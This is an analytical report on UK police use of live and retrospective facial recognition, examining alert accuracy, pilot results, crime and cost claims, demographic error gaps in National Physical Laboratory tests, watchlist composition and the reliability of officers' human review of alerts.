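Better watchlist photographs probably help too. The Met compiles its list mainly from custody images, and CCTV stills are not accurate enough to use, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A clear custody photograph can raise a wanted person's score well above the threshold and reduce the number of strangers who score that high.

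The length of the list may matter more in Cardiff. South Wales Police had a database of 500,000 images during its early deployments, according to The Verge Today. If the force searched all of them at the final, each passer-by had about 28 times as many chances of a false match as with the Met's 2026 list. London's list grew after 2020, which should have made false alerts more common.

The Met's cameras also find people on the watchlist more often than they did. They produced one correct alert per 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in 2020 and about one per 1,600 across London in 2026. Even if the rate of correct alerts had stayed at its 2020 level, the lower false alert rate in 2026 would have made about 97% of alerts correct.

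### The railway pilot

British Transport Police started its pilot on 11 February 2026 and planned to run it for six months. Its watchlist contained people wanted by the police or courts and people under court orders (British Transport Police, 2026). By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces without a correct alert. In August the force expanded the trial into London Underground stations and extended it to November (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026). By late September the pilot had cost about £320,000 and had not led directly to any arrests, according to Liang.

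At the Met's 2026 rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 correct alerts. The software is unlikely to explain the difference, because both forces use NEC's. Railway passengers may be less likely to be wanted than people on a high street, but the Met has found wanted people near large stations. At King's Cross on 15 April 2026, it scanned about 26,300 faces, got seven correct alerts and one false one, and made seven arrests. At Waterloo on 21 May, four alerts from 19,700 faces led to two arrests.

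A narrower watchlist is more plausible. Transport for London (2026) described the targets as "high harm" offenders, such as people wanted for sexual offences, robbery and knife crime. But the list would have to be very short. If its members passed as often as people on the Met's list do, a list of about 180 people, a hundredth as long as the Met's, would still be expected to produce about two correct alerts from 330,000 faces, few enough that zero would be unremarkable.

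The cameras may also have missed people, since station crowds move quickly and people block one another from view. A pilot with no correct alerts gives no evidence that the system can recognise anyone on that concourse. A test with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, would show whether it can.

### What the counts leave out

Police logs don't record people on the watchlist who pass unnoticed, and over several months there could be many of them. The Met's 2026 log implies about 2,860 correct alerts. The Met uses NEC's software, but the laboratory's 89% detection rate was for Corsight's. If NEC's did equally well on the street, it missed about 350 passes by people on the list. If it detected only half of such passes, it missed about 2,860.

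About 50 of the alerts that the Met counts as true are also unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, false alerts would rise from 17 to about 67, or 2.3% of the total, which is still a small share but four times the published one. A few entries are inconsistent, including one from King's Cross on 16 May that lists three alerts and three arrests but no confirmed matches.

A correct alert often leads to no arrest. In the 2026 log, about 52% of alerts led to an arrest, 11% to some other outcome and 37% to no action. The proportions vary widely from place to place. At Brixton on 14 May, officers made 15 arrests from 25 alerts. At Tooting on 26 March, they made 2 arrests from 15 alerts and took no action on 12.

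In 2024, fewer than half of alerts led to an arrest (962 of 2,077). Big Brother Watch (2025) concluded from these figures that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because officers may have failed to find some wanted people in the crowd.

Police put some people on the list to check whether they are obeying a court order. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham flagged a man whose order banned software that hid his browsing history. Officers found such software, and he received a 20-month sentence, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). At that year's Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. In Western Australia, half of the alerts were of this kind, and the system identified 146 registered sex offenders. It also identified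 ten people whose welfare concerned the police. Arrest counts don't measure the value of these checks or the burden they place on people who were obeying the rules.

Not every arrest leads to a charge. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests using live facial recognition between the start of 2024 and spring 2026, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. Some of the remaining cases may still have been open. Others may have involved people already charged, since 549 of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people wanted by the courts.

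The number of faces scanned includes repeat passes by the same person. A shopper who walks past a camera in the morning and again in the afternoon counts twice, as does a commuter who passes on two different days. Both sides of the debate sometimes treat the number as a count of distinct people. The Met described its Croydon total as more than 470,000 people, and London Assembly (2025) calculated an arrest rate of 0.04% from 804 arrests and nearly two million people scanned. The rate per distinct person would be higher, but the forces cannot calculate it because they delete the templates of everyone who is not matched.

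### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

During the six-month pilot, recorded crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences classed as violence against women and girls were down 21%. Comparing the same months removes seasonal effects but few of the other factors that could explain the change.

The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve somewhat even if nobody intervenes, a pattern known as regression to the mean. Crime may also have fallen elsewhere in London for reasons unrelated to cameras. A comparison area would help separate these effects from the effect of the cameras. If crime fell from 1,000 offences to 895 in Croydon and from 1,000 to 930 in a similar town centre without cameras, the estimated effect of the cameras would be 35 fewer offences, a third of Croydon's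 total fall.

The Met was already using facial recognition vans in Croydon in the year before the pilot. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* reports 249 arrests there since the start of 2024, which leaves about 150 before the fixed cameras arrived. The before-and-after comparison therefore tests a change in how the Met deployed the cameras, rather than their introduction. If the vans had already reduced crime, the 10.5% figure would not include that reduction.

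The Met's release gives percentages but not the number of offences, which matters most for the smaller category, violence against women and girls. A 21% fall from 100 offences to 79 would be within ordinary variation, but the same percentage fall from 1,000 would be far too large to be chance.

The cameras also ran for only about 100 hours, or just over 2% of the six months, judging by 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. To reduce crime by a tenth, the deployments would have had to affect offending when the cameras were off. This could have happened because officers had arrested prolific offenders or because others stayed away. According to the Met, 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon, so some of the people arrested may otherwise have offended there again.

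Offenders who stay away from a deployment may offend elsewhere. A proper check would examine the surrounding streets, and preferably other times of day, since the Met announces the place and time of each deployment in advance. Evidence from ordinary policing suggests that such displacement is far from inevitable. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, cites a 2014 review by Johnson, Guerette and Bowers that found nearby areas benefited at least as often as they suffered.

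The Fortaleza paper also describes a controlled study from Dallas, where police concentrated on violent hotspots from 2021. Researchers compared the change in those hotspots with the change in other places and found that violent crime fell by an average of 11% in the first year, with no evidence that it had moved elsewhere. The fall is close to Croydon's figure, but the crimes and places differ, and the Dallas study evaluated hotspot policing rather than facial recognition. However, in another experiment, which covered 1,919 street segments over eight months, increasing patrols by 84% had a negligible direct effect on crime.

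The Dallas result complicates any claim about the cameras' effect, because facial recognition deployments also bring extra officers to a hotspot. A good trial would randomly assign similar town centres to cameras with officers, the same number of officers without cameras, or normal policing. The difference between the first two groups would measure what the cameras add. The Croydon figures include no such comparison.

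Other claims of lower crime have the same weakness. AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* reported that Western Australia's police commissioner said shoplifting was down where the system operated, but he was speaking after one week. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported that the Met has linked facial recognition to a fall in London's murder rate. Murders are rare and have many causes, so a citywide total cannot show how much a few hours of scanning contributed.

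The Met promised to evaluate the Croydon pilot and initially had no plans to extend it. In June 2026, in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. It presented them as building on Croydon's success.

### Arrests per hour and per pound

There is stronger evidence that deployments lead to arrests than that they reduce crime. The deployments in the Met's 2026 log lasted about 1,480 hours in total, and officers made almost exactly one arrest per hour. At the Carnival, counting the hours at each of the four camera sites separately, they made one every 33 minutes, about the same rate as in Croydon.

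These hours measure camera operation, not officers' working time. Each deployment has a specialist team and several neighbourhood officers, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition*. At one arrest per hour, a deployment with ten officers would use ten officer hours per arrest, and one with 20 would use 20, excluding the time needed to prepare the watchlist and process the arrest. The log has no column for staffing, so the true figure is unknown.

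The Met says the technology saves officers' time and ultimately money. Garbett objects that the force has not disclosed the full cost of its deployments, which makes the claim impossible to check. The most useful comparison would be with other ways of finding people on the same list, such as visiting their last known addresses. A comparison with the average for all patrol officers would be misleading, because most of their work does not involve finding wanted people. The published results include no officer-hour figures for either comparison.

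Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway. The cameras clearly made a difference for a woman in Croydon who had been at large for more than 20 years after missing a court date over an assault in 2004. They probably made less difference when they found someone whom officers had been seeking for only a few days and could have arrested at home. Listing how long each person had been wanted would help to distinguish these cases.

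The available spending figures are less favourable than the arrest rates. South Wales Police spent over £3.5 million on facial recognition in about seven years, or roughly £38,000 for each of its 93 arrests. That average overstates the cost of running an established system, because the force spent £1.1 million in the first year and only about £188,000 in 2024. The railway pilot's £320,000 comes to about 64 pence per face scanned, and the pilot had led to no arrests by September.

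### Body matching leaves few records

There is no comparable table for body matching. Veritone's Track has hundreds of customers, including police departments, but customer numbers do not show how often its matches were right. The Metropolitan Police's documents on facial recognition cover live scanning, searches of stored images and searches from officers' phones, all of which compare faces. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, also plans more AI analysis of CCTV footage. That description is broad enough that it could include searches by clothing.

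Errors in body matching are also harder to count than errors in live face matching. After a live face alert, an officer can speak to the person and often learns within minutes whether the match was right. An investigator who traces a woman in a green coat through recorded footage usually doesn't meet the people in it. If the software switches to a different woman, the mistake may remain in the reconstructed route, and the second woman will probably never know.

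A police force could still measure the error rate by checking a sample of the matches the software made between cameras against independent evidence, such as a clear view of the face or a ticket record. It could then publish how many were wrong. It would also need to count the searches in which the software lost the person or found nobody, because a record of successful investigations would leave out most failures.

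## Unequal errors between demographic groups

Live facial recognition can treat demographic groups unequally in three ways. The software may raise false alerts more often for passers-by from one group (a higher FPIR). It may find people on the watchlist more reliably if they belong to a particular group (a higher TPIR). And police may expose one group to the system more than others, by placing cameras where its members live and shop or by putting more of them on the watchlist.

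A system can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in another. Suppose the software has an FPIR of 1 in 5,700 and a TPIR of 89% for everybody, but people in Northside walk past police cameras ten times a year and people in Southside once. Northsiders then face ten times the yearly risk of a false alert.

### Six groups on the same streets

The National Physical Laboratory broke down the results of its street test of Corsight's software by sex and ethnicity. The false positive identification rates (FPIR) are for a watchlist of 180,000 images, about ten times the size of the Metropolitan Police's.

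| Group | Volunteers | FPIR at 40 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 55 | TPIR at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 10.2% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Black men | 51 | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 94% |
| Asian women | 53 | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Asian men | 45 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 92% |
| White women | 82 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| White men | 86 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 86% |

At threshold 40, the FPIR for Black women was about 40 times that for White women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the White women's figure comes from about two alerts, probably for the same person, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At threshold 50, the group averages imply that 19 of the 21 false alerts were for Black volunteers, including 16 for Black women.

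The only false alerts at threshold 55 were five for a Black woman and one each for a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at this setting, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large more than 5% of the time.

Detection follows a different pattern from false alerts. The software recognised Black men most often and White men least often. Black women, who had the most false alerts, were close to the average. These differences in TPIR were not significant at threshold 55 either. The filming days may explain some of the gap, because more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest overall TPIR.

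The laboratory ran many significance tests without correcting for their number. At threshold 40 it ran eight, comparing TPIR and FPIR by sex, by ethnicity, by sex and ethnicity together, and by age. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A simple correction divides the 5% limit by eight, to about 0.6%. All four differences in FPIR remain significant at that limit, but the one significant difference in TPIR, by ethnicity, does not, because its p-value is 4.3%.

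### What the equitability test can establish

The laboratory calls a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups has negligible consequences for the people affected. In practice, a system passes if the difference is not significant. If it is significant, the laboratory checks whether the worst-affected group's FPIR exceeds 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested in national police guidance.

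The length of the watchlist can therefore decide the result. These are the expected rates for Black women, the worst-affected group:

| Threshold | FPIR, 18,000 images | Verdict | FPIR, 1,800 images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 98 | Not equitable | 1 in 980 | Not equitable |
| 45 | 1 in 200 | Not equitable | 1 in 2,000 | Equitable |
| 50 | 1 in 375 | Not equitable | 1 in 3,700 | Equitable |

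At threshold 50, cutting the list to a tenth of its length changes the result from a fail to a pass. Black women are still more likely than White women to set off a false alert, by the same ratio, but fewer of them do. If 5,000 Black women walked past, the longer list would produce about 13 false alerts for them and the shorter one about one. A rule based on consequences can reasonably treat those cases differently, but a pass is not evidence that the software errs equally often for both groups.

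The failure at threshold 50 is less certain than it looks in the table. The estimate for the longer list is 0.27%, with a standard error of 0.17%, so it is less than one standard error above the limit of 0.1%.

The pass at threshold 55 is weak for a different reason, which is that too few people had false alerts for any difference between the groups to reach significance. Of the 279 Black and White volunteers, two had false alerts, and both were Black. If false alerts occurred at random, the chance of that would be 111/279 × 110/278, or 16%. Even if three people had been affected, the chance of all three being Black would have been 6%, and a smaller test would have been even easier to pass.

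Showing that groups are equal, or nearly so, reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets the largest acceptable gap or error rate, and the data must rule out anything worse. At threshold 55, the estimate for Black women with a list of 18,000 images is 1 in 1,200, just inside the police limit. But that estimate rests on one woman, and adding two standard errors raises it to about 1 in 400. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 Black women without a single false alert. The laboratory tested against a list ten times as long, which reduces the number needed to about 300, but it had only 60 Black women.

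The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police uses, and the force cited the results to support its claim that it uses the software without bias. An expert publicly rejected that interpretation in August 2025, according to the OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025).

### When better recognition is the complaint

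Essex Police, which also uses Corsight's software, commissioned a test from Cambridge University. Computer Weekly reported that the researchers found the system correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups. The force paused its deployments. Before this test, its evidence on bias had included American test results that the supplier provided during procurement, according to its equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026).

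Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, wrote that the cameras were significantly more likely to "target" Black people. The significant result concerned correct alerts, although "target" can suggest false ones. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said more precisely that an offender who passes the cameras in Essex is more likely to be caught if he is Black.

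The laboratory's figures imply that cameras at threshold 55 would flag 94 of 100 wanted Black men and 86 of 100 wanted White men. Whether this gap is unjust depends partly on who is on the list. Among people who have committed the same offence, it is unequal enforcement. Among missing people, it puts White men at a disadvantage, because police would find them less often. In both cases, the gap does not cause anyone to be stopped by mistake, so it calls for a different remedy from unequal false alerts.

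In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator said that Essex Police had paused over "potential accuracy and bias risks" and that it was working with the force to address them.

### Eight of ten false alerts

In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. The force replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

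A small sample makes significance harder to reach but does not rule it out. The simplest check is a one-sided binomial test, which asks how often chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten if every passer-by had the same risk. If p is the share of passers-by who are Black, the probability is:

P(8 or more) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

For p = 0.4, the three terms are 0.0106, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to 1.2%. Other shares give very different answers:

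| Black share of passers-by | Chance of eight or more in ten | False alert rate for Black people relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% | 16 times |
| 30% | 0.16% | 9 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |

The Met's statement therefore holds, by the usual 5% standard, only if about half of the people scanned were Black. A two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, would lower the required share to about 44%. Nobody has published the actual share. London Assembly member Garbett gives examples of deployments in areas with large Black populations, and the highest proportion of Black residents among them is 40%. The Met also deploys in places with far fewer Black residents. The force may have used a different comparison, such as the make-up of its watchlist, but in its quoted explanation it mentions only the sample size.

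The result is still fragile, because two more false alerts, both for people who were not Black, would have raised the probability at a 40% share from 1.2% to 5.7%. The absolute risk of a false alert was also low for everybody. With three million faces scanned, 40% of them Black, it was about 1 in 150,000 for each Black face and 1 in 900,000 for any other face.

The Cambridge researchers had a similar result and described it more cautiously. Four of their six false alerts were for Black people, who accounted for 536 of 2,251 observations. By the same calculation, there would be a 3% chance of four or more if race made no difference to the risk of a false alert. According to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, they judged the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but "suggestive rather than conclusive", which would also describe the Met's figures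 better than the Met's own account does.

### How the watchlist shifts the errors

A significant result would show that false alerts fall unevenly on passers-by, but not that the software itself is biased, because the unevenness can also come from who is on the list.

Software confuses people most often with others of the same sex and ethnicity. A passer-by whose group fills most of the watchlist therefore has more chances of a false match. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call this the watchlist imbalance effect and calculate it as follows:

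P(x) = 1 − (1 − p_xx)^Nₓ × (1 − p_xy)^N_y

P(x) is the chance that a stranger from group x sets off at least one false match. The list holds Nₓ people from group x and N_y from the other group, y. The chance of a false match in a single comparison is p_xx within group x and p_xy between the two groups. When these chances are small, P(x) is roughly Nₓ × p_xx + N_y × p_xy.

The researchers tested this with ArcFace on police-style portraits of about 13,000 people. False matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men, and about a tenth as likely between a woman and a man. This table applies their formula to those proportions, taking the cross-sex rate as a tenth of the men's rate. A score of 1 is the risk for a man whose face is checked against an all-male list of the same length.

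| Watchlist | Risk for a woman | Risk for a man |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Half and half | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 75% men | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 90% men | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The measured results followed the same pattern. When men made up 75% of the watchlist, men and women had nearly the same risk of a false alert. At 90%, the risk was higher for men, even though the software was much worse at telling women apart. Software with equal error rates in single comparisons can also produce unequal rates of false alerts on the street if the watchlist contains more of one group.

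Suppose that 40% of passers-by were Black, that the software was equally accurate within each group, and that false matches between groups were a tenth as common as those within groups. If 40% of the watchlist were also Black, about 32% of false alerts would be for Black people, and there would be only a 0.3% chance that eight or more of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. That chance would rise to 4% if the list were 60% Black, and to 29% if it were 80% Black. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats everyone who is not Black as one group. But it shows that the force cannot explain the figure, and critics cannot attribute it to the algorithm, unless the racial composition of the watchlist is known.

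The laboratory's results also apply less directly to real deployments because its list had equal numbers of images from all six groups, whereas police lists come mainly from people who have been arrested. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that Black women make up 1% of arrests in England and Wales, Black men 9% and White men 69%. On a list with those proportions, a Black woman would be compared with about a sixteenth as many images of other Black women as in the street test. If only those images could cause a false match, her risk at threshold 50 with 18,000 images would fall from 1 in 375 to about 1 in 6,000. The risk for White men would be about four times as high as on the balanced list. Black people account for nearly 10% of these arrests but only 4% of the population, so they would still be compared with more images of their own group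 than their share of the population would suggest. London's lists probably contain a larger share of Black people than national arrests do.

Age may work in the same way. At threshold 40, volunteers in their twenties had the highest FPIR, 5.5%, compared with 0.9% for those over 41. The laboratory balanced its list by sex and ethnicity but not by age, and half of the people on it were between 22 and 40.

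### Where police put the cameras

More than half of the Met's 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with an above-average Black share of the population, according to Garbett's research, reported in London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Her examples are Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40% of residents are Black, Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%) and Deptford High Street in Lewisham (34%). In Croydon, the cameras scanned 128,518 faces, which led to 133 arrests, according to the London Assembly.

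The finding that more than half of deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations is hard to interpret without knowing how many areas have such populations. If 40% of areas do, 55% of deployments would be a moderate excess, but if 60% do, it would be no excess. Counting deployments also gives a quiet street the same weight as Oxford Circus, and some people on a high street live elsewhere. A better measure would be the number of scans per Black Londoner compared with the number per White Londoner, which nobody has published.

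Camera placement can compound differences in error rates. A person's expected number of false alerts per year is the number of times they pass a camera multiplied by the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for people like them. If Black residents passed cameras twice as often as other residents and had three times the FPIR, they would expect six times as many false alerts. Correcting the software so that the FPIR was equal would still leave them with twice as many. For people who object to being scanned at all, the burden depends only on where the cameras are, and it would remain even if the system made no errors.

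The Met chose Croydon partly because of its high crime rate, which may justify a deployment, but the people who live there still bear more of the burden.

### Searches of stored photographs

The clearest evidence of biased software in Britain comes from retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the software used to search the Police National Database, on mostly sharp, well-posed photographs of 401 volunteers.

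With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so accuracy could hardly differ between groups. Differences appeared when the laboratory searched for people not in the database and counted how often the software returned someone scoring above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

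A false match here affects the person in the database whose face comes up as a candidate, not the unknown person in the searched picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. If police searched for people in proportion to arrests, Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches. At a threshold of 0.7, they would make up 9% of the top candidates in searches where the right person was not in the database. White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of those candidates.

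The laboratory points out that whom police search for can matter more than the software. If police searched for equal numbers of people from all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the false candidates instead of 9%.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the results were not published until December 2025. The software, Cognitec's version 5.5, dated from 2020, and the company had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

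The Home Office has bought a replacement from IDEMIA. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a perfect score on the same photographs. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not. With no errors, there was no difference between groups. The laboratory then chose looser thresholds to see where errors would fall, which allows a comparison with Cognitec's product at similar overall rates:

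| Group | Cognitec at 0.8 (FPIR) | IDEMIA at 2,212 (FPIR) | IDEMIA at 2,010 (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

The error rate for Black people was more than 100 times that for White people with Cognitec's software, but less than twice as high with IDEMIA's newer software, where the difference was not statistically significant. The newer software is also more accurate overall.

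The perfect score applies to good photographs, and the laboratory chose the range of thresholds after seeing the results. Investigators also search with blurred CCTV stills, which would bring the two sets of scores closer together. With only 60 Black women in the test, even a perfect result cannot rule out false matches for up to one in 20 of them in the wider population.

Police were slow to benefit. A UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether forces outside a pilot of the new software were still using the old software. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm used for retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

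### Why the gaps arise

Researchers usually give three explanations for the unequal errors: too few people from some groups in the training data, photographs that expose dark skin badly, and greater resemblance among members of some groups. The British tests help to distinguish between these explanations.

The training losses described earlier push apart only the faces in the training data. If few of those faces belong to Black women, the network learns little about telling Black women apart, and its embeddings for them may lie close together. Images of different women then get high similarity scores, which causes false matches. NIST's demographic tests, which followed Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades study of errors in software that classifies faces by sex, support this explanation. They found that false match rates for many commercial algorithms differed between groups by factors of ten or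 more. Many algorithms confused East Asian faces far more often than White ones, but some algorithms developed in Asia did not.

Poor exposure removes detail from a face, so it could cause both misses and false matches. It cannot be the main cause of the gap in Cognitec's results, because IDEMIA's software showed almost no gap on the same photographs. It also does not easily explain why Black women had 25 times as many false matches as Black men. In the street test, filmed on sunny days, Black men had the highest TPIR of any group. Exposure may matter more at night or indoors, which the test did not cover.

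The same objection applies to the third explanation, that some groups look more alike. IDEMIA's and Cognitec's software were tested on the same volunteers, so resemblance among the volunteers cannot alone explain why the results differed. How similar a network rates two faces depends on which features it has learned to measure.

Black women had the highest false positive rates in all three tests, but the tests used the same 60 women. Their agreement shows that the three products have trouble with overlapping sets of people. It is weaker evidence about Black women in general than matching results from three separate groups of volunteers would be.

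### Bodies and clothing

Body matching has no comparable tests. Re-ID researchers often use "bias" to mean something other than demographic differences. *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training* (2019), for example, uses the word for false similarity caused by pose, camera view or the visible part of the body.

*A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) and *AttriBE* (2026) measure how much information body embeddings contain about a person's characteristics. Such information is a warning sign, but it does not show that errors are unequal, because a network could encode a person's sex and still distinguish between women as accurately as between men.

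*CityGuard* (2026) is one of the few re-ID papers that give results by demographic group, and it reports reducing disparities by 52 to 78%. Its categories for a collection of pedestrian pictures include race, ethnicity and language. A pedestrian's language is not visible in a picture, so these labels need an explanation before readers can rely much on the results. The paper's fairness scores also do not show how often a system would confuse two strangers at a working threshold.

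Body matching could plausibly make more errors for some demographic groups than others. Body models rely heavily on clothing, so they may confuse people whose religious or cultural dress covers most of the body and varies little in colour. The *Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* was created because the usual datasets contain few such people. Bias can also enter before matching starts, if the detector misses some groups more than others. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey, cites work on age and gender bias in pedestrian detection. A proper test would send volunteers from different groups past the same cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did for faces, and count false and missed matches for each group.

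### What could narrow the gaps

Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy. In the street test, raising it from 55 to 63 removed the remaining false alerts, but it also made everyone on the list harder to find, by roughly the same amount. TPIR fell from 88% to 81% for Black women, from 94% to 87% for Black men and from 86% to 80% for White men.

Raising the threshold in Cognitec's software from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false matches for all groups, and with them the difference in false match rates. But it created a difference in correct matches, whose share fell from 99% to 83% for Black men and hardly changed for Asian men. Such settings are also a weak safeguard because they can be reversed. Police forces persuaded the authorities to reverse a measure that had reduced the bias in database searches, after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates'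 *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

Thresholds that differ by group, which Drozdowski and colleagues suggest for future research, would target the problem more directly. In the street test, the threshold for Black women would have had to rise from 50 to about 57.5 to bring their FPIR down to the overall average. Their TPIR would have dropped from 91% to about 86 or 87%, making detection less equal. Applying the rule to passers-by would also require software to guess each person's sex and ethnicity. Police could avoid this by attaching the stricter threshold to photographs of people in that group on the list, because most false matches occur within a group and custody records already state sex and ethnicity. Yao and colleagues' correction for each person on the list, described earlier, needs no group labels. Explicit group thresholds would also raise questions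 of discrimination law.

Balancing a police watchlist between demographic groups is difficult. Drozdowski and colleagues mention adding synthetic faces for groups with fewer entries, but this would equalise the risk only by creating false matches for people who previously had few. Officers would also have to ignore any alert for a person who does not exist, which would restore the original imbalance. Police cannot choose wanted people to fit a quota either, but they can remove entries that have little reason to be there. This reduces false alerts for everyone and helps most where one group has many such entries.

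Of the ways to reduce these gaps, better software has the strongest evidence. IDEMIA's algorithm reduced the gap between Black and White people from more than a hundredfold to less than twofold at similar overall error rates, without missing more people. Retraining an existing product on more varied faces might achieve the same, but the British tests compared finished products and do not show what their developers changed. Buyers can at least require results by group, on pictures like their own, and repeat the test when the software changes.

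None of this affects where police place the cameras. Garbett wants the Met to publish assessments of bias in its watchlists, locations and tactics. For each deployment, the force could also have staff record the apparent ethnicity of a sample of passers-by, without identifying anyone, and publish the totals with the ethnic make-up of the watchlist. If eight of ten false alerts again concerned Black people, anyone could work out how surprising that was.

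## From alert to arrest: the human check

Police forces often respond to concerns about false alerts by saying that a trained officer reviews each one. The Metropolitan Police's current policy requires this, according to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). After an alert, officers compare the passer-by's image with the watchlist photograph and decide whether the match is "viable" and whether to act on it.

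The human check makes machine errors harmless only if the officer can tell unfamiliar faces apart, judges them independently of the software, has enough time to look, and can release a misidentified person without much harm to them.

### Telling strangers apart

People recognise friends even in poor photographs but are much worse at comparing strangers. Burton, White and McNeill (2010), in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, showed volunteers pairs of portraits and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The conditions were easy, since everyone faced the camera and the two pictures of a person were taken only minutes apart. Volunteers averaged only 81% correct on the 40 hardest pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

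Job experience seems to help little. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare a person standing in front of them with a photograph. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and long-serving officers did no better than new ones.

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues tested novices and specialist staff before and after four professional courses. Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on some tests. Training is therefore a weak assurance of officers' accuracy unless the force also reports how well they score.

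Some people are far better than average at matching faces. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which 184 people judged 20 difficult pairs of face images. The accuracy score is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen matching pair as more alike than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

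| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with unusual natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The examiners had up to three months and could use their usual tools, while an officer beside a camera van has neither that time nor those tools. The best algorithm in the study scored 0.96, higher than the typical examiner's score.

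### A false alert is a lookalike

These tests probably overstate how accurately an officer would review alerts. The software has already discarded everyone who looks clearly different from the people on the watchlist. Its false alerts are the closest resemblances it found among thousands of passers-by and thousands of photographs, so the officer has to judge the hardest pairs.

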